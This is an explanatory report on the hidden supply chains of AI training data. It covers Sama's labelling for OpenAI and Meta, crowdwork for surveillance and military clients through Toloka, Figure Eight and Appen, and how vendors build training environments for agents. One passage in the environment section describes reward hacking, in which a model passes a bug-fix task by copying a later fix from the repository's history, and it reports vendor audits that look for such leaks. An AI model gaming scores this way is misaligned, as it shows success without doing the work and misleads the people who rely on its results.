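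On 17 February 2022, three days after TIME published its article about Sama's Facebook moderators, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, told senior colleagues that the company would wind down its OpenAI work. Sama attributed the cancellation to the image pilot, but four employees said their managers blamed the article. Human resources staff told workers at a meeting that Sama did not want to expose them to such content again. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes a Sama spokesperson who gave a different reason, that the company wanted to focus on computer vision (AI that interprets images).

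More than one of these reasons probably mattered. The timing of Gonzalez's message makes it hard to rule out the article as a factor, and the billing document shows that the image pilot gave Sama a separate, serious reason.

None of the explanations the labellers reported mentions the pilot, so the text teams may not have known about it. If so, an inspector who interviewed them could have learned the client's name and the purpose of the text labels without hearing about the images. Sama's later public statements were not much more informative. In *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions*, Sama told The Standard that it "did not complete its pilot project with OpenAI", which fits the image work much better than the months of text labelling.

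Sama delivered its last batch of labelled text in March, eight months before the contracts were due to end. OpenAI said the contracts were worth about $150,000 over the course of the partnership. Most of the labellers moved to lower-paid work without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. One recalled that when Sama announced the decision, the workers said the project was how they provided for their families. Workers on a client's projects can therefore lose income when someone reports that client's improper order, even if they had nothing to do with it.

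### Sama's work for Meta

Meta was a much larger client. According to *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026), it first hired Sama in 2017, with about 1,500 staff labelling data. Sama did not hide this client from its workers either. In 2019 Daniel Motaung led an attempt to unionise the people moderating Facebook, and Sama wrote in his dismissal letter that he had put its relationship with Facebook at great risk. Sama says it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues. In January 2023 Sama announced that it would leave content moderation, giving up a $3.9 million contract with Facebook and cutting some 200 jobs, but it continued to train Meta's AI systems.

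That later work ran on Meta's software, so Sama may have known less about the tasks than if it had run the system itself. Grace (a pseudonym), a night-shift worker Arends interviewed, said Meta's tracking system recorded everything from bathroom breaks to daily productivity.

Grace said that Meta emptied the task queues around midnight on the day of the Swedish report about its camera glasses. If a client can withdraw tasks that quickly, it can presumably also change them, and a vendor might see the new instructions no earlier than its workers do. A check at the time of sale would be even less useful here than in the image pilot. The fullest record of the work would probably be on the client's servers. An inspector who visited only the vendor might find little beyond attendance logs and invoices.

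Grace, who had worked for Sama for more than ten years, also recalled a hunt for whoever had spoken to the journalists, with threats to "deal with" anyone responsible. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reported that Sama's redundancy notices of 16 April 2026 went to 1,108 employees after it tried and failed to keep Meta's work. Grace and several colleagues understood that the newspaper report was the reason.

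### Reporting problems at Sama, and its liquidation

Sama's executives heard about the illegal image categories because staff told them, so it matters whether workers felt able to speak up. The best recent evidence comes from Fairwork (2025), an Oxford-based research project that scores companies on their treatment of workers. It gave Sama three points out of ten, down from five in 2023. Sama cooperated with the assessment but did not allow office visits or a survey of all staff. Fairwork recruited 32 current and former workers by other routes, and they are not a representative sample.

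Sama had formal channels for complaints and whistleblowing. During the assessment it added examples of what workers could report and promised safeguards to keep complaints from affecting contract renewals. But workers told Fairwork they feared that complaining would hurt their chances of renewal, and some described bullying and threats of dismissal. As of October 2025, Sama gave none of the workers permanent contracts. Those between contracts went on "the bench", waiting without pay for work that might not come.

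Sama had begun matching the length of workers' contracts to that of client projects. Fairwork reasonably counted this as progress, because earlier contracts could be shorter than the project. But the change also ties a worker's job closely to one client's order. If a worker reported a problem with that order, they and their colleagues might lose their jobs, much as the labellers lost work in 2022.

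Fairwork's score does not measure whether the vetting rules from 2022 worked, since its principles cover pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. One principle requires a worker's contract to identify the party that hires them. For Sama's staff that party is Sama, so a company could meet the requirement without telling anyone who the client was. Fairwork also reports that Sama engages about one percent of its workforce through another intermediary, a managed services provider in India. The assessment did not cover those workers.

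After losing Meta's contract, Sama said it would continue with data annotation and model evaluation, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. But on 9 November Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that the company was winding down and liquidating its assets, according to a letter to its creditors.

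The dispute over Meta's responsibility for workers it never formally employed continues without Sama. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) describes a new call by The Oversight Lab, a human rights group, for compensation and investigations. Sama's closure could make evidence harder to obtain, including evidence about the image pilot. Apart from OpenAI's records, Sama's files are the most likely place to find the instructions that changed the order in February 2022.

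## When the purpose is hidden: military and surveillance work on commercial platforms

At least some of Sama's labellers knew they were working for OpenAI and could tell roughly from the task what the labels were for. Workers on crowdwork platforms may see a company's name and still have no idea how their work will be used.

Knowing the client's name but not the purpose of the work can even mislead workers, since someone who labels aerial photographs for Google would probably think of maps before drones. Journalists have documented that three commercial platforms, Toloka, Figure Eight and Appen, supplied surveillance companies or military projects. Their workers drew boxes, tagged videos and transcribed recordings, much as they would for a shop or a carmaker.

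### Toloka and facial recognition in Moscow

Toloka is a crowdwork platform that belonged to the Russian internet company Yandex. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Paid pennies to train tools of repression* (2024) found that Toloka had hosted tasks for two Russian facial recognition companies, NTechLab and Tevian, since at least 2019. Both supply software to Moscow's camera network, which checks the faces of passers-by against a watchlist. The European Union imposed sanctions on both companies in July 2023 for contributing to the detention of protesters.

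Some tasks asked workers for pictures of themselves. One offered people of African, Latin American or Asian descent $0.50 for five photographs, because facial recognition generally performs worse on faces that aren't white. In other tasks, workers drew boxes around the bodies in a security camera image of a girls' dance class, or watched a street clip and chose between "runs", "rides a bike" and "another action". A Pakistani worker posted one of these clips on YouTube, showing a man slipping on ice beside a playground. A reporter for The Bureau of Investigative Journalism matched the playground to a Russian news item about NTechLab's surveillance technology (*How your data ends up in AI training sets*, 2024).

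Workers in India, Turkey, Pakistan and Bangladesh did these tasks. They could often see which company had requested the work, but Toloka told them little about what the work was for. To learn more, a worker would have had to look up an unfamiliar Russian company for a task that paid a few cents. Santosh, a worker in India, was alarmed to learn that his work for NTechLab might have contributed to political surveillance.

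The investigation was possible because Toloka displayed its clients' names to workers. In Pulitzer Center's *How I Investigated the Gig Work Feeding the Global Surveillance Industry* (2024), the reporter Niamh McIntyre describes searching YouTube, Reddit and Facebook, where workers showed each other how to do Toloka tasks. Her team recorded each task's client, description and date in a spreadsheet. One video from September 2023 briefly showed that day's headlines on the worker's phone, which suggested that NTechLab was still using the platform after the sanctions. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *How we found our gig work surveillance scoop* (2024) calls the display of client names a "quirk" of Toloka. Without the names, the videos would have shown little more than anonymous people in the street.

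Toloka replied that the two companies had a contract only with its Russian subsidiary. It said the volume of work was insignificant while it moved Russian clients to a separate platform. Yandex's Russian arm confirmed in March 2024 that it still worked with NTechLab.

The evidence firmly connects the tasks to the two companies, and the companies to Moscow's cameras. It doesn't show that any particular label helped identify a particular protester. Both companies have other clients, and NTechLab says its customers run the software independently. But the Moscow system's political use is well documented. *Tips to Investigate AI Labor Abuses in the Global South*, from the Global Investigative Journalism Network, cites the Russian rights group OVD-Info, which linked facial recognition to the detention of 454 people who had protested against the jailing of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in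 2021.

American surveillance companies buy similar labour. Flock's number-plate cameras operate in thousands of US communities. *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI* (Cox, 2025) reported that the company used workers in the Philippines to classify footage of American vehicles and people. It hired them through Upwork, a general freelancing site.

### Project Maven and Figure Eight

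In April 2017 the US Defense Department launched Project Maven to have AI identify cars, buildings and people in drone footage. Google had signed up by September. According to The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018), routing the contract through ECS Federal, a staffing company in Virginia, obscured Google's part in it.

Google's employees also had incomplete information. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes a sales executive who expected the contract to bring Google $15 million over 18 months and the programme's budget to grow to $250 million a year. Google's head of cloud computing later told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million.

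The Intercept reported in February 2019 that in October 2017 Google sent raw satellite images and labelling instructions to CrowdFlower, a crowdwork platform later renamed Figure Eight. The workers labelled buildings, trees and other objects, and Google's engineers improved the instructions over the following month. The project's goal was to let a military analyst click on a building and see everything associated with it, including people and vehicles.

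In the subcontracting chain below the Pentagon, ECS was at tier one, Google at tier two and Figure Eight at tier three. Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, confirmed that the workers didn't know Google or the military was involved. He said customers could choose to show their names but mostly stayed anonymous. One former worker said the platform usually gave a reason for a task, such as helping machines to recognise a product, but didn't name the company that would receive the data.

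A reason like that can be true and still hide the end use, so Figure Eight did not need to lie to anyone. "Helping machines to recognise buildings" describes Project Maven accurately, but it would describe work on a map or a tool for insurers just as well.

It is less clear how much Figure Eight itself knew. Pleskow spoke to The Intercept in September 2018, six months after the press exposed Google's role, so his account does not show what Google told the platform when it sent the images. Google could have supplied the instructions without mentioning drones.

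At Google, about a dozen people resigned over Maven and thousands signed a petition against it. In June 2018 the company said it would let the contract expire in March 2019. The labellers had no comparable chance to object. Figure Eight had many users in Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia, some of whom would presumably have had strong views about working for the Pentagon. Pleskow said he knew of no discontent among them, but workers could not easily tell whether their own tasks were part of Maven, so this is weak evidence that they approved.

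Google's departure did not end the project. The Intercept (2019) reported that another technology vendor would take over, after passing Google's internal ethics review. Fortune (2026) reports that Google has since changed its position and agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", despite an open letter from almost 600 employees. That wording is so broad that even someone who read the contract would learn very little about the end use.

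### Appen's military contracts

Appen had been working for the US military long before it bought Figure Eight in 2019. Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026), an investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, describes $17 million in contracts that military agencies awarded to Appen between 2005 and 2020 for various language projects. Most of the money came from the Air Force or the Army's contracting arm.

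Between 2015 and 2017, Appen had three subcontracts, worth $287,500 in total, to supply language data files for a "tactical language interpreter". One of them mentions the Rivet Joint, a spy plane that can intercept communications from 150 miles away. Appen's Rivet Joint work was worth $145,000 and was for Big Safari, the secretive Air Force unit that modifies these planes.

Even a contract that names the aircraft does not show what the data was used for. It could have been used to help software process intercepted speech, test a new capability or train the crew. The Bureau found only one other mention of the interpreter, in a veterans' newsletter that described an AI system to "streamline voice data processing". The reporters sent freedom of information requests to several military units, and the most they received was 720 blacked-out pages.

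Two other contracts concerned the Somali language. In one, Appen sold a database of telephone conversations with transcripts, for building speech recognition systems. The other was an Air Force research project on "speech and audio exploitation technologies". The Bureau saw no evidence that either was connected to the Rivet Joint.

There was little Somali-language data for training computers, so buyers depended on companies like Appen to produce it. Former managers said international sanctions made it too difficult to recruit and pay people in Somalia. Appen instead looked for workers in Kenya, which has almost three million Somali residents, including more than 300,000 in refugee camps.

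Ismail, who had left Somalia as a child, transcribed and translated for Appen from the Kakuma camp at various times between 2015 and 2018. He heard clips of about two minutes, sometimes from news reports or public meetings. A speaker might be talking in a market or worrying about security in the city. He had to type exactly what he heard, including interruptions and background noise, and Appen sent back work that wasn't accurate enough. He and his friends asked each other what the work was for, because they did not know the client. The platform hid even the project manager's name.

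The managers above him did not necessarily know much more. All nine former managers the Bureau interviewed said Appen closely guarded the details of its military projects. One, called Will in the article, led teams of Somali workers. He knew that some of his projects were for military agencies and understood the technical aims, but he did not always know why the client wanted the data. He mostly thought of the work as peaceful, but on one project he felt "like I was part of a war somewhere" and could not get answers to his questions.

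The Bureau could not tie Ismail's transcription, or any other worker's task, to a military contract. The investigation's headline says that gig workers in Africa helped the US military, but the article says only that they may have. *Done Data Work?* (Kauffman, 2026) repeats the stronger claim, saying the investigation revealed "countless" workers who had unknowingly worked for the military.

The contracts were also small, averaging about $1 million a year. Appen's *2020 Annual Report* (2021) gives 2020 revenue as A$599.9 million, so by then a randomly chosen Appen task was very unlikely to be military. A Somali task may have been more likely to be, because commercial demand for Somali transcripts was probably modest in 2015, while US government agencies were certainly paying for them. Ismail's suspicion is therefore reasonable, but nobody outside Appen can say how likely it is to be right.

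Appen told shareholders about a new government division in its 2020 report. In August 2025, it said that uncertainty about US policy had made meaningful government revenue less likely in the short term, and that it was investing less in the division (Appen, 2025). Investors could therefore learn that Appen sold to governments and how that business was doing, but not which of its workers' projects were for government clients.

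### Who knew, and for how long

The workers on Toloka and Figure Eight made data to a client's specifications. Vendors also sell ready-made datasets from a catalogue. Appen does both, and the Somali telephone database it sold to the military may have come from its catalogue.

| | Toloka | Project Maven | Appen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knew the buyer | Often the workers themselves | Google and, by September 2018 at the latest, Figure Eight, but not the workers | Some managers, but not the workers interviewed |
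| Who knew the use | The surveillance companies; workers learned little | The Pentagon and Google; how much Figure Eight knew is unclear | The military buyers; a manager of Somali teams knew the technical aims but not always the use |
| Made to order or from a catalogue | Made to order | Made to order | Probably both |
| Time before the link became public | More than four years, from 2019 or earlier to March 2024 | About 16 months, from October 2017 to February 2019 | About 20 years, from the first known contract in 2005 to February 2026 |

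How long the link took to become public is a poor measure of how carefully anyone hid it. Toloka showed its clients' names to thousands of people for years, but the few who might have understood their significance were not looking. Maven's use of crowdworkers became public soonest, probably because so many people at Google knew about the project and objected to it. Appen's contracts were small and technical, and they attracted little attention at the time.

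In all three cases, journalists uncovered the purpose of the work; no worker had recognised it from the task and reported it. Kauffman's own experience shows that a worker can recognise it. She began labelling satellite images on Amazon's Mechanical Turk in late 2016 for a requester called GeoHIVE, and enjoyed looking for cranes, whales and Galápagos tortoises. Several years later, the instructions told her to mark border crossings, with examples of footpaths and tyre tracks in a desert. She stopped after a few tasks, looked into the company and found that its owner, Maxar, had contracts with the US Departments of Defense and Homeland Security.

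She still doesn't know what the images were for. Her suspicion also depended on the wording, because an instruction to mark every footpath would have produced much the same labels and might not have worried her.

### Why a catalogue breaks the link

When a client orders data, somebody in the chain could in principle tell the workers who the client is and what it intends to do with the data. A vendor that sells from a catalogue instead makes a dataset once and licenses it to many buyers, some of whom may not appear until years later. Appen's *Off-the-shelf (OTS) Datasets* advertises more than 270 such datasets in over 80 languages, all available immediately.

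Appen's *Somali (Somalia) conversational telephony* dataset contains 50 hours of phone calls that Appen collected from 1,000 people in 2011. Its listed uses are speech recognition, conversational AI and speech analytics. It resembles the Somali database in the military contract, but no source shows that they are the same.

Suppose an air force licensed a dataset like this in 2016 and a bank licensed it in 2017 for its telephone service. A contributor who asked in 2011 what the calls were for would have been told, honestly, "speech recognition", because Appen had neither customer yet. By 2017 the same recordings would have had two end uses, and the contributor could be said to have worked for both customers or for neither. To keep contributors informed, Appen would have had to stay in touch with 1,000 people and write to them after every sale.

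Data collected for one client can also be licensed to others later. Appen recorded about 80 hours of Somali phone calls for IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, which wanted systems that could search foreign speech and text using English queries. *MATERIAL Somali-English Language Pack* (Abdi, Ali and colleagues, 2024) documents the recordings, in which speakers chatted about subjects they were comfortable with, such as family, friends, sports and films. In September 2024 the Linguistic Data Consortium, a distributor of language data based at the University of Pennsylvania, released the recordings under licences for commercial and non-profit users.

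The consortium had already released 350 hours of Swahili that Appen collected for IARPA between 2012 and 2014 (Andresen, 2017, *IARPA Babel Swahili Language Pack IARPA-babel202b-v1.0d*). Another Swahili set followed this year (Amott, 2026, *MATERIAL Swahili-English Language Pack*). These entries name IARPA, so anyone can look up why Appen first collected the data, but they don't list the organisations that have licensed it since.

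Buyers may then combine a ready-made dataset with others. Trmal, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Using of heterogeneous corpora for training of an ASR system*, built a speech recogniser for Pashto, a language of Afghanistan and Pakistan, with funding partly from IARPA and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. They had about 90 hours of phone calls from Appen and 80 hours from an IARPA programme. Simply adding Appen's calls to the IARPA training set raised the system's error rate on IARPA's test recordings from 43.9 to 45.1 percent. To benefit from both datasets, the researchers had to train part of the network on all the data and keep other parts separate. A buyer who uses a catalogue can avoid placing a revealing order, but the data may fit the job less well.

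Data on a sensitive subject can still have many uses. The Bureau's 2024 article on training data mentions brokers who sell ready-made datasets of protest crowds, conflict images and recorded phone calls. A newspaper could use the protest pictures to sort its archive, and a police force could use them to improve its surveillance.

Catalogue sales also weaken one remedy. Kauffman suggests letting workers opt out of projects that build weapons or surveillance systems, just as platforms already exclude people who don't own an iPhone from certain tasks. This could work for data made to order if the client described its purpose honestly, even without giving its name. For a catalogue dataset, the vendor would also have to refuse later buyers with those purposes and find a way to check what buyers did with the data.

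An inspector would have a similar difficulty. Someone who worked on a made-to-order project might remember instructions that point to the client. The people who recorded a catalogue dataset can lead an inspector only to the vendor. The vendor's licence records might show who bought the dataset, but not necessarily why. Appen's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists RL environments among its services, alongside custom collection and off-the-shelf datasets. If a vendor sold copies of one environment to several developers, the people who built it would know no more about its purpose than the Somali callers did about theirs.

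## How training environments for agents are bought and built

Building an environment for training agents takes more discussion than labelling photographs, because the client and vendor have to agree on which software to copy, what the agent should practise and how to score its work. The vendor therefore learns a good deal about its client, but the engineers and experts it hires may not.

### From cheap labels to simulated workplaces

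Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, says developers mostly bought crowdsourced examples and rankings until about 2024, then began to want teams of engineers, lawyers, doctors and bankers who could set realistic work for agents. He was speaking at an event held by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, which published the transcript as *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*. Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026, about as many as 5,000 full-time employees would.

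Workers on older platforms labelled images for a few cents each. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price of one agent task at $200 to $2,000, and said $20,000 was possible but rare. Foody gave a wider range, from $50 to $10,000. Prices in China look similar. Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), a Chinese article about the data industry, puts one record of a complex job done across several programs at around 10,000 yuan (about $1,500).

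Much of the price is wages. A task that takes an expert ten hours at $150 an hour costs Mercor $1,500 before any profit. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to 茄子's (2026) *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, which summarises financial documents that the news site The Information obtained. Sama's labellers took home less than a third of what OpenAI paid per hour, even by Sama's own figures.

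Contracts are larger too. Barber and Denain report that they are often worth six or seven figures per quarter, and a researcher at one of the newer labs had seen some of $300,000 to $500,000. By comparison, OpenAI's three contracts with Sama in 2021 totalled about $200,000. Foody said a leading lab might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor. At $2,000 each, that would be $1.2 billion a year, more than half of Mercor's annualised revenue of $2 billion, so most of those tasks probably cost much less.

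In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) counted more than 35 new companies selling environments. Almost all were at the earliest funding stage, with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. But most of the money goes to other companies. Dagher cites an industry count in which four American companies hold more than 75 percent of the training-data market.

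The large vendors have also started to buy the small ones. In July 2026 Mercor announced that it was acquiring Deeptune, an environment company on Kourabi and Patel's list. Some small vendors may reach the labs through middlemen. *rl market*, rosikand's short guide to the industry, describes brokers whose only job is to introduce data startups to researchers at the labs.

### One order from start to finish

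Foody's example of a legal environment covers most of the steps in buying and building one, though no published account seems to follow a single order from start to finish.

The client begins by telling the vendor what it wants its model to learn. Some of Mercor's customers see a set of legal tasks they like and offer $2,000 apiece for more. Others name a goal, such as topping a particular leaderboard, and Mercor works out how many tasks that should take and what to charge. The vendor therefore knows which skill the client is trying to improve, and perhaps how far behind the client is.

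Engineers then build the applications, which in the legal example were copies of Google's office programs. Kourabi and Patel report that environment companies hire overseas developers to copy the screens of sites such as DoorDash and Uber Eats, at about $20,000 a site. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a more faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000.

An overseas developer hired to copy a website probably needs to know very little about the order, because the original site shows what to build. A copy of a food-delivery site could also be a startup's prototype or a sales demonstration, so the developer might not realise that an AI system will use it.

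Coding environments are different because they start from existing software. SWE-rebench, a public collection of coding tasks, began with 450,000 proposed changes to projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. An automated process kept the changes that solved a clear problem and came with working tests, which left 21,336 tasks. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub. A developer can do all this without a vendor, so an inspector who looked only at purchases would miss it. Kourabi and Patel also believe that some buyers acquire failed startups for their private code, and such a purchase would look like an ordinary takeover.

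Once the applications exist, experts fill them with work. For the legal environment, lawyers from large firms outlined a case based on a real project, including the emails and files it would involve, and AI models helped write the documents. The lawyers then wrote questions, such as one about an oil-tanker company's maximum liability, and a rubric for marking the answers. Dagher describes a similar project in which 256 professionals, with nearly 13 years' experience on average, spent five to ten days building simulated firms for an evaluation suite.

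These experts understand far more about the work than Victor did when he labelled elbows for Remotasks. A lawyer who writes a case file, a question and a marking scheme almost certainly knows that an AI system will attempt the task.

Before delivery, the vendor checks for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may find the fix in a later version of the code stored in the repository. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the environments Xiaomi released for its MiMo v2.6 model had leaks in their Git logs, which record changes to the code.

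Mercor tests a task by running a model on it ten times. Human reviewers and AI systems then check whether the scores match the quality of the work. The task must also be neither too easy nor too hard, because the model learns by comparing its better attempts with its worse ones and learns nothing from a task that it always or never solves. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

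Some vendors don't pay experts for tasks that are too easy for the model. Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, a first-hand account of writing mathematics questions for AI training, reports that the advertised rate was $50 an hour, but reviewing other people's questions paid only $25 an hour, and writers got nothing for questions the model solved quickly.

A vendor that tests tasks on a client's unreleased model knows who the client is, but vendors can also test on public models, which do not identify the client. In September 2026 Mercor published a guide to training a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on 1,928 tasks. The guide does not identify a purchase by Alibaba, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). Small companies that train custom models for other businesses also often start from Qwen models.

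The vendor often delivers the environment as a Docker container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. The client can then run thousands of identical copies on its own computers without involving the vendor, which helps explain why some environment companies can't say how customers use their products.

Many clients buy from the same vendor again, however. Kourabi and Patel call website copies a one-time purchase that a lab reuses for later models, while Dagher says labs find out what a model still can't do and then order more. Both can be true if a lab keeps the copied application and buys new tasks for it. According to Z Finance, Chinese buyers train models with and without a vendor's data to measure how much it helps, and permanently drop vendors whose data doesn't help. A vendor that gets repeat orders therefore learns how its client's model is doing.

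### How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google buy

The three developers buy environments in different ways, though much of the evidence is Kourabi and Patel's own estimates. They say Anthropic is often the first customer of new environment companies, and that it gives them exclusive contracts and sometimes advice on how to build. They think it works with more than a dozen such companies, probably to keep prices down through competition. They believe that to manage so many vendors, Anthropic makes them use particular sandbox frameworks (the software that isolates and runs an environment) and has built a platform for dealing with them.

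They believe OpenAI uses fewer vendors but spends more. It has bought hundreds of copied websites for ChatGPT Agent, at $20,000 each, for a total of at least $4 million. It is also building its own team to produce human data, to rely less on Surge, Mercor and Handshake. At Google DeepMind, researchers in different teams do much of the buying themselves, mainly of environments for coding and computer use. Google owns Docs, Sheets and Maps, so it doesn't need to pay anyone to copy them.

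An inspector would find OpenAI's purchases at a few large suppliers, Anthropic's at many small ones and Google's spread across research budgets. Purchase records would miss work done in-house, and one founder told Barber and Denain that labs were doing substantially more of it. Labs also partner with software companies, as OpenAI does with Shopify and Stripe. These companies probably help build environments around their own products, but accounts might show only a business partnership.

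A client's own platform or required format can reveal its identity. OpenAI runs a private platform called Feather that contractors' data passes through. A contractor who saw that name on a login page could now trace it to OpenAI, because Kourabi and Patel have published it. A required format identifies the client only if few other developers use it. Docker containers are too common for that, but an engineer who had built for Anthropic's required frameworks might recognise them in another order.

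Some Chinese developers recruit experts themselves. Novaknown's *China's Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) describes Alibaba's platform Siriser and ByteDance's Xpert, which pay teachers, engineers and architects 100 to 500 yuan a task, or roughly $15 to $75. In some tasks, they show how to assign work to a software agent. With no vendor in between, these professionals are more likely to know which company they are working for. But the platforms keep broad rights to reuse the work commercially, so its future uses are not fixed.

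### Exclusive and shared environments

A client can pay to be the only buyer. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost roughly four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. Kourabi and Patel found that most specialist companies sold under exclusive contracts. Mercor offers both exclusive and non-exclusive work. It has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on ready-made datasets that it sells to several customers, and newer labs tend to prefer these. For its most important clients, it sets up separate teams that work for nobody else.

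When an environment is built exclusively for one buyer, the people on the separate team working on it could in principle identify that buyer. If the vendor sells the same environment to several buyers, as Appen does with its catalogue of recordings, an inspector would need the vendor's sales records to identify them.

Those records might not show whether the client used an environment for reinforcement learning, for testing a model, or for producing successful attempts that another model learns to copy. The difference between reinforcement learning and copying would matter little under a ban on agents, because both train the agent.

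Whether a lab uses a dataset for training or testing would matter, but it is hard to detect because the same tasks and graders work for both. Foody described an experiment in which Mercor trained GLM 4.7, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on 1,800 tasks from its APEX Agents dataset, using about $500,000 of computing. The model's score in corporate law rose from 4.7 to 26.6 percent. A lab that bought such a dataset for testing could probably train on it without asking the vendor for anything more, so a contract that gave testing as the purpose would be weak evidence that the lab had not trained on the data.

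### Reported sales to Chinese developers

In January 2026 Kourabi and Patel wrote that they thought Surge was selling to Chinese labs such as Moonshot and Z.ai. They also believed that access to environments had contributed greatly to Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. Dagher later cited the first claim without its "we think", but that citation doesn't confirm the claim.

Forbes reported in August that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. The figure is second-hand. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, it came from two data entrepreneurs who relied on estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It covers all kinds of data work, and nobody has published a separate figure for training environments. Tencent had prepared a request for data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems.

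On 11 November the newsletter ChinaTalk named nine companies, including Surge, Mercor and Turing, in connection with work for Chinese labs. According to EconoTimes, ChinaTalk had seen data indicating that Mercor sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. This is the most specific evidence of an environment sale to a Chinese developer. Surge probably has some Chinese business too, but ChinaTalk's list doesn't show that all nine companies sold environments, and Kourabi and Patel's claim that Surge sold them to Moonshot and Z.ai remains unconfirmed.

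The known amounts also fall well short of the $500 million. Roko's Basilisk puts the Chinese share of Mercor's second-quarter revenue at about 2 percent, and AfterQuery's recurring revenue from Chinese customers at $50 million or more. Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, so 2 percent of one quarter is at most about $12 million, or less than $50 million a year at that rate. Unless AfterQuery's Chinese revenue is far above $50 million, either other vendors receive most of the money or the $500 million estimate is too high.

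Surge, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing did not respond to the New York Post's questions about their Chinese business, according to 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026). Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* reports that the founders of two rivals, micro1 and Scale AI, criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese customers, and that Mercor's chief executive denied a narrower accusation, that he had helped others copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company plans to open an office in Asia, partly to win Chinese developers as clients.

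The AI researcher Nathan Lambert visited most of the leading Chinese labs in spring 2026. According to a summary by bayesiansapien (2026), however, he found that they were building reinforcement learning data and environments themselves and that the outside data industry was of relatively poor quality. This does not rule out the reported sales, because a lab can build most of its environments and still buy some.

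Few American laws restrict these sales, as Dagher complains, so Chinese buyers had little legal reason to hide from the vendors. Even so, ten months after Kourabi and Patel's article, outsiders were still arguing over who had sold what to whom.

### What expert contractors learn about the client

The best accounts from 2026 concern Mercor and micro1. Katya, who wrote rubrics through Mercor, never learned who the client was. According to Steepworks' summary of The Verge's report about her, her $45-an-hour project disappeared within two days.

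Workers who use a model don't always learn whose it is. *Why Data Labeling Startups Are Paying HVAC Companies $150,000 For Data* describes Hogle, a former investment banker who now works for a heating and air-conditioning firm. He tests for micro1 how well AI models process invoices, fill out credit applications and do payroll. He doesn't know whose models they are, because micro1 shows them without names. Anna found out that she was working on Sparrow by asking the chatbot, but a developer could train its model not to answer.

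The contract may not name a client either. Outsource Accelerator, in an article about Mercor's contractors, reports that the academic Laura Kittel reviewed a contract that she understood to grant free rights to her existing and future papers for the benefit of any client. An expert can't identify the current client from such a clause. When Kittel tried to change it, an AI assistant told her to accept it or walk away.

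Much less is public about Surge and Turing. Surge recruited under other brands in 2023, and this still seems to cause confusion. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Surge and DataAnnotation as separate platforms, three years after Dzieza connected them. There seems to be no comparable account of what Turing's experts learn.

Experts at Mercor can at least narrow down who the client is, because its main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta was another until it suspended its work with Mercor over a security incident in March 2026, according to 茄子. An expert who builds a simulated law office can be fairly sure that a developer wants an AI system to do legal work, without knowing which developer. Toloka's workers often knew the client but not how their work would be used.

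### Who is likely to know the client and the use

The evidence suggests the following pattern for a custom order. It is partly inference, especially for the overseas engineers, whose own accounts are missing.

| | Client | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of a small environment company | Very likely, since it has three customers at most | They know it is for agents, but often not whether the client trains or tests with it |
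| Managers of the project at a large vendor | Very likely | Much the same, with more detail if the client returns with new requests |
| Overseas engineers who copy applications | Probably not | Possibly not even that it is for AI |
| Experts who write tasks and graders | Usually not, but they can guess at a few names | They know which job the AI system is learning or being tested on |

Further subcontracting would leave workers knowing less, and it does happen with recent kinds of training data. Z Finance describes a Chinese order worth 5 million yuan (about $740,000) that passed through several subcontractors, until the price per item fell to between 1.5 and 3 yuan, less than 50 cents. Workers labelled the first 5 percent carefully, and the remaining 95 percent was padding. People paid so little are unlikely to be building environments such as simulated law offices, so the example is better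 evidence about labelling. Environments are harder to pass down a chain of subcontractors because someone has to answer technical questions and fix faulty graders.

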